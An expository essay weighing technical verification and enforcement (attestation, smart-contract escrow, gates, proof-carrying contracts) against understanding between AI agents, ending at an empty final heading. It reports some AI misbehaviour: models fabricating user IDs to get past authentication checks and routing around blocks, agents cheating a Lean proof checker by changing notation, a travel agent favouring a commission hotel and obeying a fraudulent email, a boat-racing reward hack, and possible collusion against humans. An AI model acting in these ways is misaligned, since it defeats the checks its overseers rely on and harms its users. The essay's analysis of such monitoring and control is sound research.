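# Whether Technical Verification Can Replace Mutual Understanding Between Agents

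## What the tools check, and what it means to understand a counterpart

Technical verification means checking a stated property by a procedure that does not rely on anyone's word. Engineers do it with cryptography (mathematical methods for authenticating and hiding data), special hardware, and programs that carry out agreements automatically. Some of these tools also provide enforcement, which means preventing or penalising a breach whatever the other side wants. Both matter in dealings between agents, meaning people, organisations or AI systems that choose actions. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that a system receiving an AI agent's action should accept it because it carries checkable evidence of correctness, regardless of who sent it. A small case is the easiest way to see how far such evidence can replace knowing the other side.

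Suppose two AI agents that have never dealt with each other are discussing a job. One acts for a clinic, its principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for). The clinic holds 10,000 confidential patient records, some of them duplicates and some missing dates. The other agent acts for a data firm and offers to clean the records by Friday for $500, show them to nobody else, and delete its copy afterwards.

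Before agreeing, the clinic's agent needs to know that the offer really comes from the firm, that the firm's software will clean the records properly, and that the records will stay private during and after the job. The firm's agent needs to know whether the clinic has the $500, who decides whether the work has earned it, and whether the clinic is entitled to hand over the records.

### Five tools and the sentences they support

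Each of the usual tools lets a checker confirm one precise claim, but the agent often needs a different, similar-sounding claim.

A digital signature uses a pair of matching keys, which are long numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a message. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. From a valid signature, the clinic's agent can conclude that whoever signed the offer knew the private key that matches the firm's public key, but not that the firm made the offer, because a thief with a copy of the key could also have signed it.

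A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing beyond its truth. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe a use that fits the clinic's case. Suppose the firm cleans records with a trained model whose weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, are a trade secret. The firm publishes a short fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights without disclosing them, and later attaches a proof to the finished file. The clinic's agent can then assert that the agreed model, with weights that match the fingerprint, produced this file from these records, but not that the file is clean, because a bad model run faithfully would also pass. The proofs also take a lot of computation. Allen and colleagues cite a benchmark in which proving took about a minute for models of some 18 million parameters, and they say the largest language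 models are several orders of magnitude out of reach.

Remote attestation is a signed report from hardware identifying the software running on it. Some processors can run a program in an isolated region that the machine's own operating system cannot read or alter. In *RFC 9334*, an architecture document from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, a machine produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and the party making the decision relies on the result. In one of its examples, a healthcare system sends patient records to a machine only if it can establish that the machine is in a good state. The healthcare system's agent can then say that a key vouched for by the chip maker signed a report that software with a particular fingerprint is running in isolation. It cannot say that nobody can get at the records, because the software itself might forward them and,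 as Allen and colleagues stress, the isolation protects against hostile software but by design does not withstand an attacker with physical access to the machine.

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a public log that many computers keep in agreement, each repeating every computation. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, describes a contract for jobs of this kind. The client pays the fee into escrow, where neither side can simply take it. The provider submits a reference to the finished work, such as a fingerprint of the file. An evaluator, whom the client names at the start, then marks the job complete, which releases the fee, or rejects it, which refunds the client. The firm's agent may assert that the contract will pay the firm if the evaluator marks its submitted job complete. It may not assert that the firm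 will be paid if it does the work, because the client may name itself as evaluator, and if the evaluator stays silent past the expiry date, anyone can trigger a refund even though the firm has submitted the file. Such standards are still new, and *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards aimed directly at AI agents had reached final status.

A formal proof of a program is a mathematical argument, which a computer can check, about everything the program could do. It covers every run in advance, whereas a zero-knowledge proof of the kind above covers only one. Given a formal proof for the firm's duplicate remover, the clinic's agent could assert, "On every list in the agreed format, this program returns a list in which no two entries share a name and a birth date." It could not assert "This program removes the duplicates", because a patient may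 appear once under a maiden name and once under a married one. The proof also doesn't ensure that the firm runs that program, so the clinic would want an attestation as well. Xia and colleagues observe that engineers can formally verify a rule-based bot against its specification but cannot do so for a language model with 13 billion parameters, at least with current proof systems.

### Specifications, oracles and the trusted base

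The sentence about names and birth dates is a specification, the precise statement against which a checker tests conduct. Gabbay shows how such a statement can become something that a cryptographic proof can handle. The method translates logic into arithmetic, with zero for true and any positive number for false. A claim that two quantities are equal becomes the square of their difference. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if every one of them is, and "or" becomes multiplication. Let *i* be the number of records that went in, *d* the number of duplicates, *o* the number that came out, and *b* the number of dates still blank. The specification "the output is the input less the duplicates, and no date is blank" turns into

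(*o* − *i* + *d*)² + *b*² = 0.

With 10,000 records in, 300 duplicates, 9,700 records out and no blanks, the left side is zero and the work passes. If the program had lost ten more records, the left side would be 100 and the work would fail. But a program that wrote 1 January 1900 into every blank date would also pass. Gabbay acknowledges that a certificate establishes the translated claim, but not that the claim was the right one or that the translating program was free of bugs. Gabbay writes that the gap between a specification and what people require "cannot be closed by mathematics, logic or cryptography alone".

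A deal can depend on facts that lie outside every computer taking part in it. An oracle is a source that supplies such facts to an automated agreement. Often, several servers fetch the same data independently and a program combines their answers, which gives a reliable result if the share of dishonest servers stays below some limit, such as a third. Allen and colleagues note that this establishes that a weather report came from the named website, not that it is raining in New York. The firm's agent could use an oracle to establish that the regulator's website lists the clinic as licensed, but this would not show whether the patients agreed to the transfer. In the escrow contract, the evaluator serves as the oracle, because the file stays off the blockchain and the contract can act only on the evaluator's mark.

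The trusted base of a guarantee consists of the parts that must work correctly for it to hold. A zero-knowledge proof and an attestation can support nearly the same claim, that a given program produced a given output, but they have very different trusted bases. According to Allen and colleagues, the proof relies only on the hardness of certain mathematical problems, though Gabbay would add the translating program and whoever set the proof system's parameters. The attestation relies on the chip maker, whoever has custody of the machine, and the absence of leaks through side channels. Its advantage is low overhead, less than 7% when running a language model with 8 billion parameters.

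### What a gate can enforce

The clinic cares about conduct over time as well as single computations. Computer scientists describe conduct as a sequence of steps, and a requirement, or property, as the set of sequences that satisfy it. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave exact definitions of two basic types of property. A safety property requires that some forbidden thing never happen. "The firm's agent never sends a record to a third party" is a safety property, because any violation occurs at a definite step and nothing the agent does later can undo it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happen, such as "the clean file comes back". No finite stretch of conduct violates this requirement, because the file could still arrive.

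Let α be a finite stretch of conduct and β an endless continuation of it. *P* is a safety property if every sequence outside *P* begins with some α such that αβ is outside *P* for every β. *P* is a liveness property if for every α there is some β such that αβ is in *P*. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the overlap of one safety property and one liveness property. In "Send the file to nobody else, and do send it back to the clinic," the first clause is a safety property and the second is a liveness property.

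A gate is a mechanism that checks each step before it happens and blocks any step that would break a rule. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), proved that mechanisms of this kind can enforce only safety properties. A gate can use only the finite record of steps so far. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and any such record could still lead to it, so no step ever gives the gate a reason to block it, even if the good thing never happens. In Schneider's example, which is close to the clinic's deal, a gate permits the provider no action except delivering the service once a customer has paid, but the provider can comply by doing nothing.

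Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, finds the same limit for AI agents that send email and move money. Ray's gate must allow or block an action before it takes irreversible effect, and must never interfere with an agent that is obeying the policy. Even with perfect answers to the yes-or-no questions its rules depend on, such a gate can enforce only safety properties. For example, it cannot enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it also blocks cases in which the confirmation would have come. A mechanism that holds the payment until the confirmation arrives can enforce the rule. Escrow similarly replaces "the firm delivers" with the safety property "no money reaches the firm before the evaluator approves", which protects the clinic's $500 but does not ensure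 that the firm sends the file.

Two of the clinic's other terms are hard to enforce with a gate, for different reasons. "By Friday" is formally a safety property, since a missed deadline can't be undone. But a gate enforces terms by blocking actions, and Schneider points out that no mechanism can stop time. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, built this into the theory by separating the actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe.

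Confidentiality is harder to check. Whether the firm's messages give away a diagnosis depends on what they would have been had the diagnosis been different, and a gate can check only what the firm actually does. A gate can enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's rule that a program send nothing after it has read a file, but that would also stop the firm from returning the clean records. The clinic would have to add an exception for itself and then identify every way the software could send a message, and Schneider warns that some of these are buried deep in the system.

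These limits apply to gates, but a formal proof can establish a liveness property from the text of a program, typically by finding a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of records left to process. The proof assumes that the machine keeps running, and the firm can still switch it off.

### Three senses of understanding

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to keep AI agents within rules, finds that monitors that check an agent's actions as it runs give guarantees for one step or a short stretch. It also finds that no current system reliably extends those guarantees to whole tasks at scale. In tests on τ-Bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools, language models made up user IDs that got them past authentication checks, and found other unsafe routes after a check blocked the direct one.

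When a counterpart (the other agent in a deal) keeps trying other routes, it helps to know its goals, meaning the outcomes it works towards and how it ranks them. Knowing these goals is one thing people mean by understanding a counterpart. For example, it would help the clinic's agent to know whether the firm's agent is working for the fee and the prospect of another job next month, or for a copy of 10,000 medical histories.

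Predicting what a counterpart will do in cases nobody foresaw is different from knowing its goals. Suppose the firm's agent notices, halfway through the job, that two drugs on one patient's list are dangerous together. It could warn the clinic, change the record, or carry on fixing dates. Someone who had watched it do a thousand jobs might guess correctly without knowing its goals. Knowing a counterpart's goals isn't always enough to predict its actions, either. For example, anyone can say what a chess grandmaster is trying to do, but few can predict the next move.

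Two agents may also mean different things by the same term. The clinic may use "duplicate" for one patient entered twice, while the firm uses it for two identical rows. "Delete" may or may not include backups. Even agents with compatible goals and steady habits could sign the same sentence and each be surprised by the result. Fully understanding a counterpart means knowing its goals and what it means by its terms well enough to predict what it will do in cases that no agreement covers. Understanding comes in degrees, and an agent can wrongly believe that it understands its counterpart.

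We can now ask more exactly for which deals a set of checked sentences gives as much assurance as understanding would. Let *S* be the set of all the ways the firm could behave without making false any sentence that the clinic's agent can check, and let *A* be the set of ways the clinic could accept. Assume for now that each trusted base holds. If *S* lies inside *A*, knowing the firm's goals would not change the clinic's decision, and it could sign with a stranger or an enemy. If some conduct is in *S* but not in *A*, the clinic needs either another sentence to check or grounds to think the firm will not behave that way, and understanding is one source of such grounds. Without the assumption, the clinic has to compare the risk that a trusted base fails or the unchecked conduct occurs with the risk that it has misread the firm.

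The clinic can put its $500 into escrow without knowing anything about the firm, as long as it names itself as evaluator, although the firm then has good reason to ask what sort of client it is dealing with. Handing over the records is riskier, because everything stated above could be true of a firm that returns a flawless file and keeps a copy, unless the clinic has also established that the attested software sends nothing anywhere else.

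## The case that enforcement can replace knowing a counterpart's goals

Supporters of enforcement hold that, for a wide range of deals, engineers can restrict a counterpart to actions the other side can accept. They advise the clinic to spend less effort finding out what the firm wants and more limiting what the firm's agent can do.

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, made an early and influential version of this case in the 1990s, when he coined the term "smart contract". He proposed building contract terms into hardware and software so that a breach becomes expensive, sometimes prohibitively so. He described the vending machine as a primitive ancestor. It releases a drink in return for coins, and the owner can leave it unattended as long as breaking it open costs more than the coins inside are worth. The owner doesn't need to know anything about the customers. Most deals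 also depend on intermediaries. In *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes* (2001), Szabo argued that a protocol has a weak point wherever it requires people to trust an intermediary, and that guarding against the intermediary's failure or dishonesty is often the most expensive part of the system.

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) draw on the economist Douglass North to argue that people have always cooperated without knowing one another's intentions. Legal contracts and the institutions that enforce them make this possible, because someone who expects a penalty for a breach has a reason to keep the agreement. These institutions are third parties that people must trust, so North and Szabo differ on whom to rely on, but neither argument requires anyone to know the counterpart's goals.

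Ciliberto and colleagues think that courts will do this job less well for AI agents. The law does not generally treat an AI agent as a person who must answer for a breach, although the company behind it may be liable. Even if it did, a legal duty alone would not make the agent care about breaking it. Compensation also can't undo some harms, such as the clinic's patients having their diagnoses made public. Training an agent to follow human intentions makes it more likely to comply but doesn't guarantee it. They conclude that agreements with AI agents need enforcement that prevents a breach, whatever the agent wants.

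### A research programme built on the idea

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public research funder, has based a programme on a similar view. The second version of the programme's thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), lists three things that people need from the agents that act for them: alignment with the user's preferences, enough intelligence for the task, and the ability to coordinate with other agents that have competing objectives and may be hostile. ARIA leaves alignment and intelligence to the AI industry. It believes it can separate coordination from both and make progress "even with 'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents".

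The economic reason for relying on enforcement is the cost of making a deal, which covers finding a counterpart, negotiating, and enforcing the result. ARIA gives the example of a delivery van whose agent pays the agents of a street's residents for the pollution it causes. Nobody today would draft a contract or study the van company's motives over two pence, so a deal this small will happen only if a cheap mechanism makes those motives irrelevant. In another example, a lender proves that it has deleted a borrower's financial history after making its decision, which is the same kind of proof the clinic wants from the firm.

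The clinic's agent could deal with a misaligned counterpart, but it would still have to understand the clinic. ARIA's list of the parts an agent needs begins with one that turns a user's vague wishes into a formal security policy, and ARIA asks how to avoid losing control of an agent when that policy misstates the user's goal.

ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) describes a £49.8 million programme. Grants of £100,000 to £3 million will go to four to six teams building open-source tools, and to three research centres and four to twelve other teams doing fundamental research. The research topics include formal definitions of security for AI systems, ways of checking that a sensor reading or a biological sample is authentic, and agents that design their own security protocols. ARIA also plans an Arena, a public competition with an initial prize pool of £8 million. Each agent will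 receive a task and a set of security policies, deal with other agents live, and be scored on finishing the task and following the policies. Red teams will enter only to make other agents break their policies. In February 2026, ARIA expected the Arena to open by the end of the year. It planned to test the thesis but had no results yet.

ARIA says it doesn't know how to apply results from the Arena safely in real use, or how to steer away from harmful outcomes. It leaves open whether two agents can safely talk in ordinary language or whether they need limits on what they say to each other. It acknowledges that speeding up autonomous systems without interpretability, the ability to see why a system acts as it does, could be a significant risk. It also worries that agents that learn cryptography could collude against humans. This last worry complicates the thesis, because a tool that lets two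 agents rely on each other whatever their goals would also help two agents that intend to cheat their users.

### How a proof-carrying contract works

Ciliberto and colleagues have designed a mechanism of the kind ARIA hopes for. It is meant for two kinds of user. One has an AI assistant that might obey an instruction hidden in an email. The other hires an agent from another company and cannot tell whether the agent favours that company's products. Both want the agent to be free to work but unable to break certain terms.

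The usual approach is a list of rules about which actions the agent may take. Whoever writes the list must foresee every situation in which a permitted action could do harm. It is easy to say that a self-driving car must not crash, but very hard to list every situation in which braking or accelerating would lead to a crash. Ciliberto and colleagues instead ask the parties to state only what must remain true, and the agent must then show that each action keeps it true.

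The parties start by writing a contract in a formal language. They define a *state*, a record of the facts that matter to the deal, such as the money committed so far and who has received each document. They write a condition C, and a state *s* complies with the contract if C(*s*) holds. They also specify the goal the agent must reach to be paid, the tools it may use, and the part of the state it may see.

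Each tool comes with a model of what might happen when someone uses it. The model, D(*i*, *s*, *s′*), is true if a call with input *i* that starts in state *s* could pass through state *s′* before it ends. The model must cover everything that could happen during the call, including failures, half-finished payments, and changes that the tool doesn't cause, such as a hotel cancelling a room. It may also include things that never happen.

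The agent works inside the Airlock, a closed environment with no way to act on the outside world except through the contract's tools. Suppose that the agent sees the view *v* of the state and asks to use a tool with input *i*. The Airlock then works out the statement that the agent must prove:

For every state *s* that complies with the contract and looks like *v*, at least one *s′* satisfies D(*i*, *s*, *s′*), and C(*s′*) holds for every such *s′*.

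In other words, no possible outcome of the call breaks the contract, whatever the true state is behind the part the agent can see. The condition requires at least one *s′* because "every outcome complies" would be vacuously true of a call for which the model allowed no outcomes.

The agent has to supply a proof of this statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. It can write the proof itself or get it from a separate program. The Airlock passes the proof to a small checker and runs the call only if the checker accepts it. If the checker rejects it, the agent gets an error message and can try something else. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the untrusted side has the harder task. The computer scientist George Necula divided the work the same way in 1997, with a method in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe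 to run.

It matters that the Airlock forms the statement itself. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which AI agents cheated a system for submitting Lean proofs by changing the notation, so that the checker verified something other than the intended claim.

The world can also change while the agent searches for a proof. Meanwhile, the Airlock keeps running a control routine that reads the state and can correct it or close the contract. The agent's proof must cover every state that could arise within a stated number of control steps, and the Airlock rejects the call if the proof comes too late.

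### A travel contract

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the design with a family whose agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 EUR, including fees. It may send the passport only to the designated consulate. Every hotel it books must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, produced by an AI model and a prompt that both sides fixed when they signed. The Airlock holds the passport and, separately from the travel budget, the agency's 300 EUR fee in escrow. The agency earns the fee when all three nights are booked and the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses, or 30 days pass, the family gets the fee back.

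The agency's agent has a motive the family cannot see. The Hotel Belvedere pays the agency a commission, so the agent asks to book it for the first night at 260 EUR. The model of the booking tool includes a state in which the booking has gone through, and that state complies only if the Belvedere has a recorded rating of at least 7. It has no rating, so the statement that the call complies is false. A sound checker will therefore accept no proof of it, and the Airlock refuses the call. The agent then asks for a rating and gets a 5. Asking again gives the same 5, because the Airlock keeps its first answer for the same hotel and evidence.

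The agent next tries the Hotel Aurora and asks to book the first night for 900 EUR. The proof must show that the states before and after the booking both comply. Before the booking, the agent has committed nothing, and the state complies as it did earlier. Afterwards, the agent has committed 900 EUR, which is under the 2,000 EUR limit. The only booked hotel is rated 8, and the passport has not been sent anywhere. The proof succeeds, and the Airlock makes the booking. If the agent then asked for a second night at 1,200 EUR, the total would be 2,100 EUR, so no proof could exist.

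A simpler gate that capped each night at 600 EUR could also have kept the family within its budget, but it would have refused the Aurora, even though the family can afford 900 EUR for one night and 500 EUR for each of the other two, a total of 1,900 EUR. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that their gate is as permissive as a safe gate can be. Given the same view and the same tool models, any gate that never allows a call that might break the contract must also refuse every call whose statement is false.

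Later in the example, the agent reads an email that claims to come from the visa office and asks the agent to send the passport to a new address. The agent tries to send it, and the Airlock blocks the call because the address is not the consulate's. The Airlock only checked whether the call complied with the contract, and did not detect the fraud, just as it did not detect the commission.

The contract also protects the agency. The Airlock rejects the agent's claim to the 300 EUR while the visa is pending, but accepts it once the consulate has granted the visa, without the family's approval. In the Ethereum escrow standard, by contrast, a client can name itself as evaluator and refuse to pay for good work.

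### Why the guarantee holds for a hostile agent

The argument is by induction. The control routine starts the contract only in a compliant state. Suppose the state complies when some later operation begins. If the operation is a call from the agent, the checker has accepted a proof, so every state in the tool's model complies. The model includes everything that can really happen, so the state complies throughout the call and at its end. If the operation is a step of the control routine, the contract's designers have already proved that it keeps the state compliant. Either way, the next operation starts from a compliant state, and the same reasoning applies.

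This argument holds whatever the agent's goals are. A hostile agent may send any requests and supposed proofs, in any order, but the Airlock will run only the calls that satisfy the contract. The parties write down what they can accept, and the gate blocks everything else, to the extent that the contract describes it.

This would not work if the agent could reach the world by another route. If it could delete messages from a mailbox while the Airlock was reading them, the designers would have to predict what this particular agent would do, and the family would again depend on understanding its counterpart. The designers could instead write models that allow for anything any agent might do, but if those models included a breach during every call, no call would ever pass. The Airlock avoids this choice by isolating the agent. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, with isolation, any state a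 tool can reach while the agent is present, it could also reach with none of the agent's processes running. The designers can therefore examine each tool once, without the agent, and the result holds for every agent that uses it.

The guarantee is a safety property in the sense of Alpern and Schneider. The family knows that the agent will not overspend or misdirect the passport, and that the agency won't collect its fee before the trip and the visa are in place. But the family can't be sure of getting a holiday, because an agent that does nothing for 30 days breaks no clause and leaves the family with its 300 EUR and no trip.

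The Airlock handles deadlines better than a gate that can only block actions, because the control routine can close the contract while there is still time. Ciliberto and colleagues use the same idea for costs that grow on their own. Suppose a company lets an agent run computing jobs within a budget *B*. The bill so far is *b*, it can grow by at most *r* per hour, and stopping the jobs takes up to *h* hours. Because the bill keeps growing during the shutdown, the contract requires *b* + *rh* ≤ *B* rather than just *b* ≤ *B*. With a budget of 1,000 EUR, jobs that cost 50 EUR an hour and a shutdown that takes two hours, the control routine must begin the shutdown before the bill passes 900 EUR.

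### The seven assumptions

The proof depends on seven assumptions, none of which concerns the agent's character or aims. Different people have to answer for them.

| Assumption | What it means | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checker | If the checker accepts a proof, the statement is true. | All parties rely on the same open checker, and can require several independent checkers to agree. |
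| Coverage | Each tool's model includes every state that the tool can really pass through. | The builders of the tool, and the outside services it uses. |
| Control | The contract starts in a compliant state, and the control routine keeps it compliant. | Whoever draws up the contract, with a proof that the Airlock checks before the start. |
| Gate | The Airlock runs only the exact call whose proof it has accepted, and only in time. | Both parties check the Airlock's open software by remote attestation before they sign. |
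| Fidelity | The recorded state stays a true description of the world. | The builders of the tool, and services such as the payment company and the hotel. |
| Adequacy | If the record is true and complies, the protection that the parties wanted is in place. | The parties themselves. |
| Isolation | The agent can affect the world only through the gate. | The provider of the Airlock. |

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties review these assumptions before signing and decide how to treat each one. They may prove the assumption, make a named party responsible for it, reduce the risk with tests and monitoring, or accept the risk.

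The travel budget shows how fidelity and adequacy work together. For each payment, let *r* be the amount the Airlock reserves in its ledger, *u* the payment company's spending limit, and *a* the amount the hotel charges. The Airlock records the reservation before it requests the payment, so *u* ≤ *r*. The payment company blocks any charge above the limit, so *a* ≤ *u*. The contract caps total reservations at 2,000 EUR, so total charges can't exceed that amount either. An inspector can confirm the first inequality by examining the Airlock's software and checking who holds the payment credentials. The second is a promise by the payment company.

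The hotel bookings depend on a similar promise. The Airlock can verify that a confirmation came from the booking service, but not that the hotel will hold the room. The family therefore no longer has to trust the agency's agent, but now has to trust a payment company, a hotel, and the hardware behind the attestation, which attackers can also target.

Supporters can reply that this is a good exchange. The payment company serves many customers and has a record anyone can examine, whereas the agency's agent may be new and may change from week to week. The verification work can also be reused. Ciliberto and colleagues propose packaging each tool with its model and proofs in a module, so the payment module can serve thousands of contracts with different counterparts. Understanding those counterparts instead would mean starting again with each one. The reply is strongest for routine deals through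 established services and weaker when a contract depends on a service as unfamiliar as the counterpart.

### What remains unproved or untested

Ciliberto and colleagues have published the formal definitions in Lean, with computer-checked proofs. The travel agent session, however, is an illustration with simplified proof scripts, and they report no experiment that measures how well agents work under such contracts. They say an evaluation should measure whether the contracts capture what people want, whether agents can find the proofs in time, and whether the system does useful work with acceptable overhead. They add that it should count completed tasks as well as breaches, since an Airlock that refused every call would have no breaches.

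Agents may often fail to find a proof. No general procedure can settle every statement that could be written in such a contract, and even a true statement may have a proof that takes too long to find. When this happens, the family loses a booking, but the contract is not broken. Ciliberto and colleagues expect ready-made modules and AI systems that prove theorems to keep the problem manageable, but they have not yet tested this.

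Writing the contract may be harder still. A family could require a flight and a hotel but forget to require that the dates match. Every call would then pass, and the trip would be useless. Gabbay's cryptographic certificates have the same limit. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using "formalizer" agents to draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language, and look for outcomes that comply but nobody would want. They leave building and testing these agents to future work. The expert that rates the hotels can also go wrong, for instance if a hotel writes its description to impress the model.

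If the firm's agent runs on an outside company's model, that company receives everything the agent reads, even if the Airlock checks every tool call. The travel contract avoids part of this confidentiality problem by hiding the passport's contents from the agent. But an agent that cleans patient records may well have to read them, so the clinic would need to treat the model's host as a recipient of the records or have the model run on protected hardware.

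Ciliberto and colleagues share ARIA's worry about collusion. Two parties can use binding commitments to hold together a harmful scheme or to make a threat believable, and the Airlock would enforce those terms like any others. They suggest that some contracts should need outside approval, but say that deciding which agreements to allow requires institutions that their design does not provide.

Finally, the proofs cover only one agent under one contract. Ciliberto and colleagues leave multiple agents that share resources, and chains of subcontracts, to a second paper. So the travel agency could not yet use these results to hold another company's agent to the family's terms when subcontracting the visa application. ARIA's example of a van that bargains with the agents of a whole street of residents is even further from what they have proved.

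## The case that verification is narrow and needs understanding beside it

Critics of the enforcement programme make two claims that people often conflate. The first is that verification moves trust elsewhere instead of removing it. The second is that enforcement and understanding solve different problems, so agents do best with both. Someone can accept either claim without the other. The clinic's director might think attestation only replaces trust in the data firm with trust in a chip maker, and still see no reason to learn what the firm wants. Or she might think the chip is flawless and still want to know the firm's goals before deciding what deal to offer it.

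### Trust that moves

The 2008 paper that proposed bitcoin described a system for electronic transactions "without relying on trust". In *There's No Good Reason to Trust Blockchain Technology* (2019), the security specialist Bruce Schneier argues that bitcoin still requires trust. People who pay with it no longer rely on a credit card company, but they have to rely on the cryptography, protocols, software, computers and network. Each of these is often a single point of failure, and nobody can undo the damage afterwards. If a smart contract has a bug, or the owner of the coins forgets a password, the money is lost.

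Schneier writes that "verification isn’t the same as trust". Societies encourage trustworthy behaviour through morals, reputation, institutions with laws, and security systems such as locks and audits. In banking these work together. Banks care about their reputations, laws limit customers' losses from fraud, and security technology makes theft harder. In Schneier's view, blockchain enthusiasts concentrate on the technology and ignore the rest, even though people choose their bitcoin wallets and exchanges by reputation and someone still has to decide when to override the rules.

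In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, the computer scientist Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Hadfield (2018) explain why specifications are usually incomplete by comparing a contract with a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's actions during training. For most deals, nobody can write a contract that settles what each party owes in every circumstance. Designers of reward functions have the same difficulty, so mistakes in rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets without finishing the race.

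Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take another example from earlier work on AI safety. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. When a vase is later in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker who is also paid per box, under a contract with no term about vases, walks around it because she knows she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. Courts and customs have in effect added the missing term to her contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust way to align AI systems with people will also have to draw on norms from outside the reward function.

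They write about a designer and the machine the designer builds, whereas the clinic and the firm are strangers. But the clinic's specification has the same weakness as the robot's reward, since a file full of invented dates could satisfy it. Combining their point with Schneier's gives the following argument.

1. Passing a check does not show that its specification captures what the parties want.
2. If the check needs facts from outside the machine, a pass does not show that their source is right.
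3. Nor does a pass show that the machine running the check, its software and its cryptography work as they should.
4. Therefore, anyone who acts on a pass relies on whoever wrote the specification, whoever supplied the facts, and whoever built and runs the machine.

The clinic could add a check on any of these, such as a formal proof of the software, but the new check would have its own specification and machine. Premise 2 doesn't always apply, since a zero-knowledge proof that an agreed model produced a file needs no outside facts. Premise 1 matters more for some terms than for others. A family can state a limit of 2,000 EUR precisely but would struggle to define a pleasant trip.

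The conclusion leaves open whether the clinic is better or worse off. Schneier goes further, calling blockchain solutions "often much worse than what they replace", but this judgement is about public blockchains as they were in 2019 and does not automatically apply to attestation or formal proofs. Schneier also suggests a useful test for any such system, asking how people could abuse trust in it and whether those abuses are better or worse than the ones possible before.

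The argument also doesn't involve the counterpart's goals. If the clinic relies on a chip maker, it would learn more by investigating the chip maker than by investigating the firm. The worker with the boxes doesn't need to know her employer's goals either. She avoids the vase because she can predict what her community would punish, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that learning a community's norms is a different task from learning one person's preferences. What she should do would change if the boxes held urgent medical equipment or if the vase were sacred. Two strangers under the same legal system can leave gaps in a contract because both can predict roughly how a court would fill them. AI agents may lack this support because, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out, penalties such as damages and lost work are hard to apply to machines.

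### Why commitment and understanding do different work

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) is a clearer source for the claim that agents need both verification and understanding. It describes four capabilities that support cooperation: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. In one example, a self-driving car is trying to cross several lanes of heavy traffic. Another car benefits from understanding this intention, and communication between the cars would make that easier. The second car may make room only if the first commits to moving on rather than staying in its lane. Institutions such as congestion charges can improve the situation for all drivers.

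Dafoe and colleagues use "understanding" broadly. An agent understands, in their sense, if it adequately takes into account the effects of its actions, what another agent will do, or the beliefs and preferences behind the other agent's behaviour. It need not reason about any of this, because evolution or training could have fitted its behaviour to the other agent's.

They separate these capabilities because cooperation can break down when agents lack information, but also when they have all the information they need and cannot make a believable promise. The Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard example in game theory, isolates the problem of promises. Suppose the clinic sends its payment at the same moment as the firm sends the clean file, and either could send a fake. If both are honest, each gains 3. If both cheat, each gains 0. If only one cheats, it gains 5 and the other loses 2. Each side gains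 more by cheating whatever the other does, because 5 is more than 3 and 0 is more than −2. Both will cheat even if they know all this, including each other's goals.

Suppose the firm can bind itself to send the real file if and only if the clinic sends real money. The clinic gains 3 by paying and 0 by cheating, so it pays. An unconditional promise would not work, because the clinic could cheat and gain 5. The firm needs a way to check the payment and a commitment device, meaning something that compels it to keep its promise, and escrow can supply both.

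An investor and an entrepreneur who are thinking of starting a business together may each know something the other doesn't about whether it would succeed, leaving neither confident enough to put money in. An enforcement mechanism could hold them to any contract they signed, but they don't yet know whether they should sign one. Each needs to share what they know in a way the other can believe. Technical tools may help with this too. Dafoe and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that let someone use data for one narrow purpose while the owner keeps the rest private.

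In practice the two problems often occur together, and Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that solving one can substitute for solving the other. If a lone cheat in the clinic's exchange gained only 2, both sides would rather deal honestly, but if neither knew this about the other, each might send a fake out of fear. They could convince each other of their preferences, or the firm could bind itself to send the real file. With the firm bound, the clinic would gain 3 by paying and 2 by cheating, so it would pay without knowing anything about the firm's goals. In cases like this, the supporters of enforcement are right.

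Dafoe and colleagues argue that agents can, in principle, cooperate if each knows the other's strategy, meaning how it would respond to anything that might happen. But there are usually far too many possible strategies to consider, nobody can observe a strategy directly, and agents may have reasons to misrepresent theirs. So it often helps to know what lies behind the behaviour, such as preferences and beliefs. This matters most at the start of a relationship, when neither side has experience to show that cooperation will work.

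More understanding can also do harm. If two agents know exactly how many times they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma, each can work out that the other will defect in the last round. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Agents that reason fewer steps ahead may go on cooperating. Dafoe and colleagues add that knowing a counterpart's weaknesses makes that counterpart easier to coerce.

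### The risks of commitment on its own

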